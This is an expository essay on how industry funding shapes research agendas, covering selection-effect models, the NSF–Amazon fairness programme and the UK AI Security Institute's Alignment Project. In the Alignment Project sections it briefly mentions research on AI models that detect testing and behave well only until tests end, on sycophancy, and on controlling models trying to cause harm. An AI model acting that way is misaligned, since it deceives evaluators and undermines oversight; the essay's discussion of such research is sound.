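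The model is highly simplified, and nobody has fitted it to data on a real field. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of such models, treats it as a counterexample to the common assumption that industry money corrupts science only by corrupting scientists. The model shows that the money can also corrupt science in another way, but not how often this happens. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated a less simplified community in which industry steers scientists toward experiments that are unlikely to teach them much, or publicises only misleading results. Schöppl likewise concluded that the threat was plausible.

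Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows from the start how favourable each scientist's method is, which no real sponsor does. They built a version of the model with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn whom to fund by trial and error. They expected the bias to weaken, but the company still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied widely it could push the community to the wrong answer. The company had to keep experimenting, though, and it failed if it committed early to the scientists who had looked promising in the first few rounds.

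The study also tested a funder that chose scientists at random. When this funder operated alongside the company, methods had to vary more before the company could mislead the field. The study did not compare random funding with funding by merit, so the result does not show which works better. Real lotteries for research money usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check.

They also object to a policy of ignoring company-funded work. A public funder can do this only if it knows which work companies funded, and scientists often fail to disclose it. The policy could also affect a great many applicants in computer science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a study in which the large majority of computer science academics had at some point received money from a big technology company or worked for one.

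### An illustration with two lines of research

In Holman and Bruner's model, all the scientists study the same question, and some get the wrong answer. Selective funding can also bias which questions a field studies (agenda bias), since new researchers often pick up their supervisors' subjects as well as their methods.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real field. Two lines of research, A and B, start at the same size. A company likes A, and its money makes A grow 1.2 times as fast as B in each round, where a round might be a grant cycle of a few years. After *n* rounds, A's share of the field is

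1.2<sup>n</sup> ÷ (1.2<sup>n</sup> + 1)

Line A's share comes to about 71% after 5 rounds and 86% after 10. Line B's share falls from 50% to 14% only because A has grown, and B may not have lost any money or people.

Now suppose a public funder's reviewer never learns who sponsors whom, but prefers applicants with longer publication records. In the first round, the preference has no effect because the records are equal. From the second round onward, A's researchers have published more. If the reviewer's preference makes their line grow a further 1.1 times as fast, its advantage becomes 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 per round.

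| After round | A's share with company money only | A's share with company money and the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% |
| 10 | 86% | 94% |

Hiding the sponsor's name from the reviewer does not help, because the company's money has already affected the publication record. The relative gap widens only if the reviewer favors the longer record more than proportionally. If a public funder divided its money in proportion to past papers, both lines of research would grow at the same rate, and A would keep its relative lead without extending it. Real competitions often favor the longer record more strongly, since a funder that can afford only the top-ranked proposals may reject one with a slightly shorter record.

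Suppose the funder reserves some public money for line B. If it does this from the start, and the money makes B grow 1.2 times as fast as it otherwise would, B keeps pace with A and their shares stay equal. If the funder waits until round 10, the same boost only holds B's share at 14%. To draw level with A by round 20, B would have to grow 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast as it would without the money.

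Catching up is harder with the biased reviewer still in place, because B would have to grow about 1.73 times as fast to do so by round 20. If the funder also told the reviewer to disregard the length of publication records, 1.57 times as fast would be enough. Growth this fast may be impossible however much funders spend, because a neglected line of research has few supervisors to train the people it needs.

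None of this would count as capture under the test set out earlier, because the company never pushed the public funder to do anything. The funder applied a reasonable standard of merit and reinforced the company's preferences by accident. A search of their correspondence would find no evidence of pressure, so a funder that wants to detect a selection effect has to track what its field studies over time.

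### When public grants follow company money

Under matched funding, a public grant requires or rewards a contribution from a company. Funders reasonably value the contribution because it stretches a public budget and suggests that somebody expects to use the results. But matching also lets the company direct public money. If a programme adds a pound for every pound from industry, a company that spends £1 million decides the subject of £2 million of research. Such a programme gives no money to questions that no company wants answered, however important they are.

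In the illustration above, the company's money gave line A an extra 20% growth per round. Public money could offset that advantage, but matching the company's money pound for pound would increase it. If the public money had the same effect as the company's, A would grow 40% relative to B each round. A would then have 84% of the field after 5 rounds and 97% after 10, even if no reviewer were biased.

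*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) says that public funders such as UK Research and Innovation and the Australian Research Council increasingly expect applicants to have industry partners. A partner can help an application by promising staff time or data instead of cash. Microsoft's research arm was listed as a partner on more than £340 million of grants from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. That figure is the value of the grants and does not show how much Microsoft contributed or whether it influenced the research topics.

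Kirkham objects mainly that applicants need to know a company before they apply. A researcher whose work annoys the big technology companies will find it harder to recruit a partner, and may therefore avoid such work. Universities add to the problem when they top up company grants with their own funds. In Kirkham's example, a department turns a small Facebook grant into a full PhD scholarship, so the company sets the subject of a doctorate for a fraction of its cost.

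Kirkham proposes to ban this kind of matching. Universities would instead place a heavy charge on company grants, much like a levy, and spend the proceeds on other academics' research with no industry connection. They would also stop counting company-supported grants when judging an academic's performance. In public competitions, the funder would choose the winners first and then assign each project a suitable partner from a panel of companies. Applicants would no longer need industry connections, and nobody would waste time arranging partnerships for proposals that fail.

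The case for these changes rests on argument, since Kirkham did not measure how much matching has shifted research. Assigning partners afterwards should work well where several companies could do the job, but less well for a study of one company's product, because that company could still decline to take part. A ban on top-ups might also lead companies to fund whole projects themselves, giving them less control over public money but perhaps more over each project.

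A funder could keep some of the benefits of matching funds by limiting them to programmes meant to help industry, such as work on manufacturing or chip design. Matching funds are a poor way to support research on a product's harms, because the companies best placed to contribute are also those the findings could hurt most.

### Evidence that sponsors change research agendas

There is good evidence that the mix of questions companies fund differs from the mix public health needs. The University of Sydney review found that industry prefers research on things it can sell. It also covered seven studies of internal company documents, which showed industries reshaping entire fields by prioritizing topics that supported their legal and policy positions. In another ten studies in the review, researchers who were surveyed or interviewed were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities.

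Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado, gave more examples at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Gambling companies tend to fund research on the psychology and genetics of people who become addicted, which directs attention away from the games. Food companies fund more work on single nutrients, which they can add to their products, than on whole diets.

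The tobacco industry is the clearest example. Five cigarette companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which supported some projects with peer review and some without. None of the peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. They covered questions such as whether carpet fumes were harmful and whether an office plant improved the air. The companies did fund work on second-hand smoke, but without peer review, and they used it in court.

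Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction" and argue that technology companies do it too. Research can shift blame from a product's design to its users even when every finding is true. The paper cites research in which Facebook argued that users' choices contributed more to polarisation than its algorithm did, and the support that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave to studies of "nudges" that discourage people from sharing false stories.

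Members of the same team later examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*). About half the papers (49%) had ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through recent funding, employment or collaboration with the companies' staff, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. A public funder relying on these disclosures to discount company-supported work would therefore miss most of it.

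The companies' support was highly concentrated, as expected from a selection effect. The researchers found ties for only 21% of the 1,210 authors. They added up each author's years of funding or collaboration with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these high-profile papers almost always had a tie.

Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, but they received only half as many citations each, so a lack of scientific interest is unlikely to explain why there was less work on platforms. In three other areas, including mental health, the proportion of papers with industry ties was about what chance would predict,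 so any influence the companies had did not extend to every sensitive subject.

These figures cannot show what caused the pattern. The companies may have selected researchers who already studied misinformation, or researchers may have switched to the subject after receiving company support. Company support may also follow scientists' success rather than cause it. Separating these explanations would require comparing what researchers worked on before and after they were funded, as Holman and Bruner did for Morganroth.

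It is also harder to show that company money changes universities' agendas as a whole than to show that companies fund what suits them. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that existing studies look for direct ties between academics and companies. These studies would miss researchers who take no company money but follow an agenda others have set, like the unfunded cardiologists who adopted the quick test.

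### Whether public funders offset the effect

In the illustration, public spending stays the same when a company funds line A. A public funder could instead respond by spending more on B. Suppose it has £100 million, split equally between the two lines, and a company then gives £50 million to A. If the funder changes nothing, A has two thirds of the total. If it moves £25 million from A to B, each line has £75 million, which for B is £25 million more than it had before the company gave anything.

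Public funders of AI research have probably had enough money to change what the field studies. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, checked the funding acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. Acknowledgements leave out some support, and company spending on AI has grown enormously since 2022, but in those years public and non-profit funders together could have influenced academic projects much more than industry could.

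There is less evidence that funders do compensate in this way. The heart-drug researchers received public grants on top of company money, and matched funding combines the two by design. In the social media study, independent researchers produced most of the work on platform dynamics, which could be a sign of partial compensation, but that area remained much smaller than the other. Officials could also overcompensate. If they stop funding a subject whenever a company funds it, the company controls the only research on it, which is dangerous when the subject is the company's own product.

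### Whether lines of research compete

The illustration also treats a larger share for A as a loss for B. This is right when both lines need the same grants, students or journal space, but not when work on one helps the other or when a company brings in money and ideas that the field would not otherwise have had.

Some evidence suggests that industry broadens research. *Industry funding and university professors' research performance* (Gulbrandsen and Smeby, 2005) studied academics in Norway. According to the summary in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), those with industry funding published more, and the money let them study more novel and interesting topics. The sociologist James Evans similarly found that companies support exploration of new areas, while governments tend to pay for replication and refinement in established ones (*Industry collaboration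 enhances academic science, sociologist finds*, University of Chicago, 2010). But he warned that the balance could tip too far toward industry if government support declined.

Evidence from Germany is less favourable. Hottenrott and Lawson (2013), in *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research*, surveyed science and engineering groups at German universities. Large firms were more likely to influence a group's agenda when more of its budget came from industry. Groups that took ideas from large firms published less over the next seven years, and their papers received fewer citations each. Groups that took ideas from small and medium-sized firms showed neither pattern and had more patents. Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2010), in *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity*, also found that industry funding may reduce publication while improving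 the quality of applied work, as measured by citations in patents.

The German results support the idea that company money changes what academics study, but they conflict with a key step in Holman and Bruner's model, which is that industry funding helps researchers publish more. If researchers with industry ties publish less, they should lose influence and train fewer successors, and the selection effect should weaken or reverse. The Norwegian results support the model on this step, since the funded academics published more. The difference may depend on the field and on what companies want. A firm that pays for a confidential solution to an engineering problem may leave an academic with little to publish, whereas a firm that wants public evidence in its favour has reason to encourage papers.

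AI research looks more like the Norwegian case. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may have picked the strongest researchers, but a reviewer who rewards citations will favour company-funded applicants either way.

The findings on novelty are less reassuring than they seem, because a new topic can still suit the sponsor. The carpet studies may well have been novel. A company could likewise open up several original areas of AI safety research while avoiding any that might lead to restrictions on its products. Counting new topics would then make the field look healthier, even if nobody had studied the ones the company avoided.

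AI safety subjects probably compete more for some resources than for others. Alignment research mostly needs people trained in machine learning, while research on emotional dependence on chatbots also needs psychologists, so alignment research can grow without taking staff from research on dependence. The two compete much more directly when a public funder has a single budget for "AI safety" and one panel ranks all proposals. An alignment researcher with many company-supported papers could then outrank a psychologist who is just starting to study dependence. A funder can avoid this by giving each subject its own budget and comparing proposals only within the same subject.

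## Company money in public AI fairness and alignment programmes

Two public funders have run AI research programmes partly on company money. In 2019 NSF and Amazon started a programme on fairness in AI, which deals mainly with systems that treat some groups worse than others without good reason. NSF and Amazon each planned to contribute about $10 million, and NSF called for proposals each year from 2019 to 2021. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches serious risks from AI, launched the Alignment Project. The fund has grown to more than £27 million, and its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

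Private letters and emails exposed the sugar and alcohol cases. Most of the evidence on the two AI programmes comes from published rules, which show what companies could do at each stage but not what they did.

### The review firewall in NSF's programme with Amazon

Under its 2021 call, NSF ran the peer review alone, and Amazon could not observe it or receive information from the proposals. NSF gave the company only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and how many received each rating. After choosing the winners, NSF passed on their names, email addresses, institutions and budget requests so that Amazon could pay its share.

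The call also barred Amazon's employees and consultants from applying on the company's behalf. An academic who consulted for Amazon could still apply if another organisation was their main employer and they took part only as its employee. A winner could therefore have a financial tie to Amazon.

These rules strictly protected the competition itself. Amazon had no list of applicants that it could use to favour a friend or block a critic, and no company observer attended the reviewers' discussions. The rules were less clear about what would happen after the decision, the stage at which the NFL balked at paying for Robert Stern's study of brain injury. NSF and Amazon wrote that they intended to support every winning project jointly, but each would manage its own awards at its own discretion.

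### What NSF and Amazon settled outside the review

NSF and Amazon wanted the research to make AI more trustworthy so that it would be "readily accepted and deployed" against major social problems. NSF said in 2019 that it expected the projects to broaden acceptance of AI and help the United States profit from the technology. Fairness research can make people more willing to accept AI, but it can also show that they should reject a particular use of it. That possibility mattered to Amazon, which was selling face-recognition software to American police forces when the programme began.

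The list of topics was broader than the aim. It included accountability, harmful effects and statistical methods for detecting bias in systems already in use, and research on any of these could embarrass a company. But the call narrowed the range of projects by requiring the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science and every project to show "computational innovation". NSF would also return any proposal without a section on embedding the work in real systems through testing, pilots or deployment.

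A sociologist who wanted to interview people rejected by a hiring algorithm would need a colleague with computing expertise to lead the project, a new computational method, and a plan for testing it in a real system. She would struggle to write that plan if she suspected that employers should not use such algorithms at all.

These requirements could have arisen without company influence, because NSF's computing directorate ran the programme together with its social science directorate, and computing officials naturally fund computing. The 2021 call was also more open to social science than the 2019 one. It added sociology, economics and decision science to the relevant disciplines. It also added participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help to design it, to the topics. But the 2021 call was stricter about who could lead a project. In 2019 NSF expected the lead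 researcher to have computing expertise but listed no restriction under eligibility. By 2021 it had made computing expertise an eligibility requirement for the lead researcher.

The 2021 call also discussed how to measure fairness. Under statistical parity, a bank lends to the same share of applicants from each group. Under calibration, applicants given an 80% chance of repaying should repay about 80% of the time, whichever group they belong to. If the groups repay at different rates, the bank usually cannot satisfy both. A computer scientist can prove that the measures conflict, but choosing between them is a question of values. NSF acknowledged this and wanted policymakers, business leaders, product developers and the justice system to inform the choice. It did not list the people the systems judge, such as loan applicants and defendants.

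It is unclear who drafted the language about acceptance, so Amazon's influence on that aim is possible but not proven. NSF and Amazon presented some of their expectations jointly, but NSF traced its interest in fairness to other sources, including a 2017 forum of the National Academies and the Royal Society and the US government's 2019 plan for AI research. Officials may have had their own reasons for wanting AI to be accepted, just as dental officials had already given up on restricting sugar.

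#### Amazon's own terms

Amazon paid its share through a separate contract or gift to each winner. It could require progress reports in its own format and ask researchers to join calls, attend meetings or host on-site reviews. NSF told researchers not to share confidential information with Amazon and kept its own project reports from the company. Amazon's scientists could advise a project only by invitation, and nobody had to follow the advice or use Amazon's products. Winners had to publish their results promptly, although they could hold back data and software long enough to file for a patent.

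These rules would have made it hard for Amazon to suppress a result. They could do less about the pressure on a researcher who reports regularly to a company and hopes for more of its money. The call named Amazon Research Awards, the company's own grant scheme, as another source of funds for fairness research.

Amazon also gained rights over the results. Researchers could seek patents only if they gave NSF and Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to the project's inventions and other works. Amazon could use a publicly supported method in its products without paying, and could pass that right on to others. The licence was not exclusive, so researchers could still license their work to Amazon's rivals. An ordinary NSF grant gives such a licence to the government but not to a private company, so these terms are the clearest sign of Amazon's bargaining power.

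The software rules suited Amazon as well. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, lets anyone use and change a program but requires people who distribute an altered version to share it on the same terms. NSF and Amazon ruled out copyleft licences and required permissive ones, which let a company build the code into a closed product. Permissive licences also benefit start-ups and universities, which can reuse the code just as freely. But a researcher who built a tool for detecting bias could not require companies to share their improvements to it unless NSF and Amazon both agreed to an exception.

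#### Benkler's criticism and the awards

The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler attacked the programme in *Nature* in May 2019, days before the first letters of intent were due. He accepted that Amazon would have no say in NSF's peer review, but argued that the company still had contractual, technical and organisational means of promoting projects that suited it. He also thought that NSF was giving Amazon the legitimacy of its review process, and so weakening public research as a counterweight to company-funded research.

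NSF had already said in the call Benkler was criticising that Amazon would supply part of the money and play no role in selection. It presented the partnership as a good match because NSF could bring many disciplines together and Amazon wanted to build fair AI. NSF's position answers a charge of favouritism, but Benkler objected to everything around the selection. The terms on reports, meetings and licences support his point about contracts. They do not show that Amazon used the partnership to steer anyone's research.

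The awards included some uncomfortable subjects. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University organised members of the public to look for bias in AI systems, and a team at Columbia University worked on fairness in auctions, pricing and marketing, all central to Amazon's business. Two examples cannot show whether the programme as a whole leaned toward safe topics. A fair test would compare its awards with the fairness grants NSF made without Amazon in the same years, for instance by counting how many projects examined a named company's product or considered whether an organisation should use AI at all. Even a large difference would not show whether Amazon or NSF's computing directorate had caused it.

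### The Alignment Project and its backers

The Alignment Project has many more funders. It began with about £15 million from a coalition that included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, AWS and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department, helped to add £12 million in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. AWS contributed free cloud computing credits, as its executive John Davies told the UK government at the launch. Unlike the alcohol trial, which could not have gone ahead without the drinks companies, the Alignment Project could have funded most of its work without OpenAI's money.

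British ministers described the project in much the same terms as NSF had used for its programme with Amazon. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research directly addressed it. Months before OpenAI joined, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the government had made a similar argument at the launch. Governments that want economic growth from AI can conclude without a company's prompting that safer systems will sell better.

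#### OpenAI's case for outside research

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. The company says its own researchers have an advantage in work that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are better placed to develop theories and unusual ideas that do not fit any company's plans. It adds that today's leading methods may stop working as AI advances, so the field needs people whose approaches would not all fail for the same reason.

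This is a good argument for diversity, and a company that acted on it would weaken the selection effect. It also implies a division of labour that suits the company, with outsiders working on theory while company staff study the most capable models from inside. Independent researchers are also useful for checking what a company reports about its products, which theoretical work does not do.

OpenAI states that its grant neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, and only let the fund pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, because applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant, which was too late to shape the first call. If the fund's £27 million were split evenly among 60 projects, each would get £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them. Unlike in the matched funding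 described earlier, where a company chose the subject and public money was added, here a public body chose the subject and the company added money.

However, OpenAI's statement concerns a single round. A company that has given once may be likely to give to the next one, and officials who hope for another gift have a reason to avoid a call for proposals that would annoy it.

### Who wrote the alignment agenda

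UK AISI staff and their collaborators wrote *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which Benjamin Hilton, who worked on alignment at the institute, published in August 2025. Hilton (2025) explained that the team deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. A company that wanted to steer public money toward its own favourite methods would probably not have asked for areas to be chosen this way.

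The choice of subjects still reflected the experience of the people who made it. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants that some subjects got more detail largely because the institute's staff or collaborators had worked on them. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, an overview of the agenda on a forum for alignment researchers, acknowledged that many of its questions dealt with scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to check directly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, helped propose debate in 2018 while working at OpenAI. An idea from a company can therefore reach a public agenda without any pressure from the company,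 because a scientist still believes in it after changing jobs.

UK AISI also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. It did not suggest lists from groups that study how AI products affect consumers or workers. Applicants were free to ignore the suggestions, and including two company lists among the three does not amount to control of the agenda.

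*Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) covers ways to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. It lists one co-author only as "Buck", apparently Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. Shlegeris is also one of the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers, who, according to UK AISI, guide its direction and research focus.

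At least two of the other advisers have had company ties. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not a backer. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, almost a year before the project began. The institute's website and the government's February 2026 press release, which announced OpenAI's grant, both listed his university post but not his OpenAI role. A reader of the official list would therefore not learn of his tie to one of the largest company donors. The omission does not mean that Kolter did anything improper, and he was an adviser before OpenAI joined the coalition.

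Ties to non-profits matter too. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Advising on a programme's direction is different from choosing its winners, and Bengio may have had no part in the decision. UK AISI could settle such doubts by publishing who stood aside from which decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) has only one sentence on conflicts of interest, a promise to consider them from the first quality review onwards.

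### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, so fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded. The process had four main steps:

1. Applicants submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach.
2. After checking eligibility, UK AISI passed the applications to its research sponsors, the institute's own experts. They judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the strength of the team.
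3. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for several weeks to improve its proposal.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a board made the final decisions.

The sponsors stayed off the last panel so that they could not advocate for teams they had helped. This rule was sensible, but most of the rejections had already been made by then. About 700 applications failed at the first stage and 41 at the second. The institute planned to report the first results about a week after the deadline and gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. Outsiders checking whether the programme favoured some kinds of research should therefore look first at the first-stage rejections.

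The published rules did not include a firewall like NSF's. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". AWS and Anthropic were already members, so the rule would have let either company assess applications, including those from researchers who had criticised it, though this is not evidence that either did so. The rule may have existed mainly for public bodies and charities that can fund only certain kinds of work. The Canadian research institute CIFAR, for example, funded four Canadian projects at $165,000 each for the first year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). UK AISI could have accommodated such funders while barring companies from scoring applications.

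Under one of the assessment criteria, applicants were invited to consider how their research met "industry or regulatory needs". This wording gives regulators' needs equal standing with industry's, so a project that helped a regulator restrict a product could in principle have scored well.

#### Conditions and the missing second round

Winners keep the inventions they make with the money but must grant the Alignment Project a royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. The published terms do not specify whether companies in the coalition may use it. The terms also protect publication less than NSF's, which required every winner in the fairness programme to publish promptly. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on who was paying. For-profit applicants could receive venture capital in exchange for equity, and investors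 may want to keep valuable findings private. A standard right to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous information, would have protected researchers better.

The government promised when it announced the awards in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. Later in the year, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and nothing suggests that a company caused the change. More than 700 teams had put forward ideas without success. Those who planned to improve their ideas for a second round lost a source of public money, and some may turn to companies.

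### Which safety questions the Alignment Project covers

UK AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Public descriptions of eight of them show the kinds of question the fund supports.

| Topic | Project | What the researchers want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and inspectable reasoning | Scientist AI, from LawZero | Can an AI system tell fact from opinion and reason in a way that people can check? |
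| Incentives and rules | Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere | What rules would keep a deployed AI system under control, and what should it remember or forget? |
| Training | Physicists at Stanford | Can a more predictable training method steer models toward safer behaviour? |
| Testing | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Can models detect that someone is testing them? |
| Mixed technical methods | Four Canadian projects | Can tools from fields such as game theory, statistics and physics help with alignment? |

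Some of this work could be awkward for AI companies. The ELLIS Institute team studies models that recognise when they are being tested, which may behave well only until the test ends. Strong evidence of that would cast doubt on the evaluations that companies use to justify releasing a model. Research on control also assumes that a company's model may be dangerous. The Canadian projects include two from researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) said they aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure, which is useful to both the public and the companies that sell AI.

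None of the eight projects mainly studies what a product does to its users. They are not a representative sample, but the programme's scope makes such projects unlikely among the other 52. To qualify, research had to address either how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security" or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The scope therefore covers systems that go wrong in a particular way, whereas a companion chatbot that encourages lonely people to talk to it for hours may be doing what its maker intended. Research on that chatbot would examine the company's choices, and aligning the chatbot better with the company's wishes might make the harm worse.

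Biased decisions about loans or jobs also fit the programme poorly, because they can ruin someone's life without threatening collective security. Many questions about values fit poorly too. The programme has no priority devoted to whose intentions an AI system should follow when a company, its customers and the wider public disagree, or to whether companies should build some systems at all.

The boundary is somewhat flexible. UK AISI welcomed proposals on governance and policy if they matched its priorities, and confirmed that applicants could study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A psychologist could perhaps have studied dependence through a proposal on sycophancy, but she would have had to present it as a failure of alignment and compete with hundreds of technical proposals that fitted the call without reframing.

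An alignment fund can reasonably concentrate on alignment, and UK AISI supports other subjects elsewhere. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for research on subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse, with up to £200,000 per project. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the institute also chose 20 projects on how AI affects social systems and critical infrastructure, including healthcare and financial markets, with seed grants of up to £200,000 each. Those 20 grants could total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's funding, and a single alignment project could receive £1 million. Companies may not have wanted this difference, but their contributions have widened it, since OpenAI's grant alone was more than £4 million.

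### What a firewall at the award stage can protect

A review firewall protects only researchers who have already entered a competition. Suppose 100 teams have good ideas for studying the harms of AI. The terms of the call exclude 50 of them, and another 20 stay away because they distrust the sponsor or do not want to report to it. Even if reviewers choose fairly among the remaining 30, the firewall does nothing for the other 70. It is still worth having, because without it a company might also remove its critics from the 30.

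The two programmes were weak at different stages. NSF kept Amazon out of the selection but shared the programme's public aims with the company and let it attach its own terms to the money. UK AISI gave its funders more freedom to score proposals, but OpenAI joined too late to influence the first call. A funder could combine the strengths of both by publishing its priorities and call before inviting companies to contribute, barring them from the review, and paying out their money from a single pool on the funder's own terms. Under that arrangement, Amazon would have had no separate agreements through which to obtain reports or licences.

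The funder would also need to set the companies' payments in advance, so that none could withdraw after seeing who had won grants. Some companies would refuse these terms, and the programme would be smaller. That loss may be acceptable for a fund like the Alignment Project, which had other backers, but a programme that depended on one company might never start.

Even a firewall would protect only the questions that officials thought to include. If officials and companies both see public distrust of AI as the main obstacle, a call for proposals may favour research on building trust over research on whether the distrust is justified, and the firewall would not reveal the gap. A funder could reduce that risk by asking people with no stake in AI's adoption to comment on a draft call, and by publishing any changes that companies requested.

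A firewall is also less effective when companies contribute something other than cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British government was putting £100 million into a laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. Even if officials chose every project without consulting either company, the researchers would still depend on both to carry out the work.

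## Appointments, reviewers and conflict-of-interest rules

A review firewall limits what a company can do as a funder, but companies can also influence a programme through the people who run or advise it. An official may have come from an industry, hold shares in it or hope to work there next, and a reviewer may rely on a company for grants. Public funders can't simply avoid such people, because they are often the ones who know the subject. The usual safeguards are appointments that need more than one authority's consent, and conflict-of-interest rules. NSF lost much of the first safeguard in 2025 and 2026.

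### Who runs the National Science Foundation

When Congress created NSF in 1950, it also created the National Science Board to oversee the agency and approve its budget. Board members serve staggered six-year terms so that no president normally replaces them all at once. On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members by email and gave no reason, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

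The board had been losing influence for some time. Several members said the White House budget office had told NSF's leaders not to show the board the agency's spending plans, although approving the budget was one of the board's main legal duties. The administration had also abolished 14 NSF advisory committees in 2025, and the agency had lost more than 30% of its staff since January of that year.

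Former members could only guess at the reason for the dismissals. The biologist Roger Beachy suspected the administration wanted to make way for a new council to advise its nominee for director. The astrophysicist Keivan Stassun thought the administration might have wanted to stop the board from lobbying Congress to protect NSF's budget. Neither explanation involves a request from an AI company.

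Only Congress can abolish the National Science Board, but the president can fill its empty seats without Senate approval. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) traces this to a 2012 decision to drop Senate confirmation for board members. The law still requires members to be eminent in their fields, but that would not exclude an eminent scientist who works for an AI company.

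The NSF director needs the Senate's consent. The last confirmed director resigned in April 2025, and in February 2026 President Trump chose Jim O'Neill, a biotech investor and former health official, to replace him. *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (Quinn, 2026) describes O'Neill as an ally of Peter Thiel, the technology investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. O'Neill would have been the first director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Reyes (2026) argued in *Trump's Nominee to Run NSF is Unqualified, Conflicted, and a Threat* that O'Neill would tighten the administration's control over an agency that Congress meant to be independent.

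News reports differ on what the Senate did with O'Neill's nomination. The health committee had scheduled a vote for 18 November 2026 without first holding a hearing, and two Democratic senators objected to this in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing* (2026). Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026) quoted the medical news site STAT as reporting that the committee had "rejected" O'Neill. SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026) carried a report that the vote had been pulled.

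*Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director* (Knott, 2026) reports that the committee called off its vote on O'Neill and that its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, said he would not support him. The committee never formally rejected O'Neill, though losing the chairman's support had much the same effect. Cassidy said that O'Neill, as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, "did not do enough to stand up for science". He also doubted O'Neill's independent judgement because O'Neill had been involved in firing the agency's previous director. These objections concerned O'Neill's independence from the administration, and Cassidy did not mention his investments.

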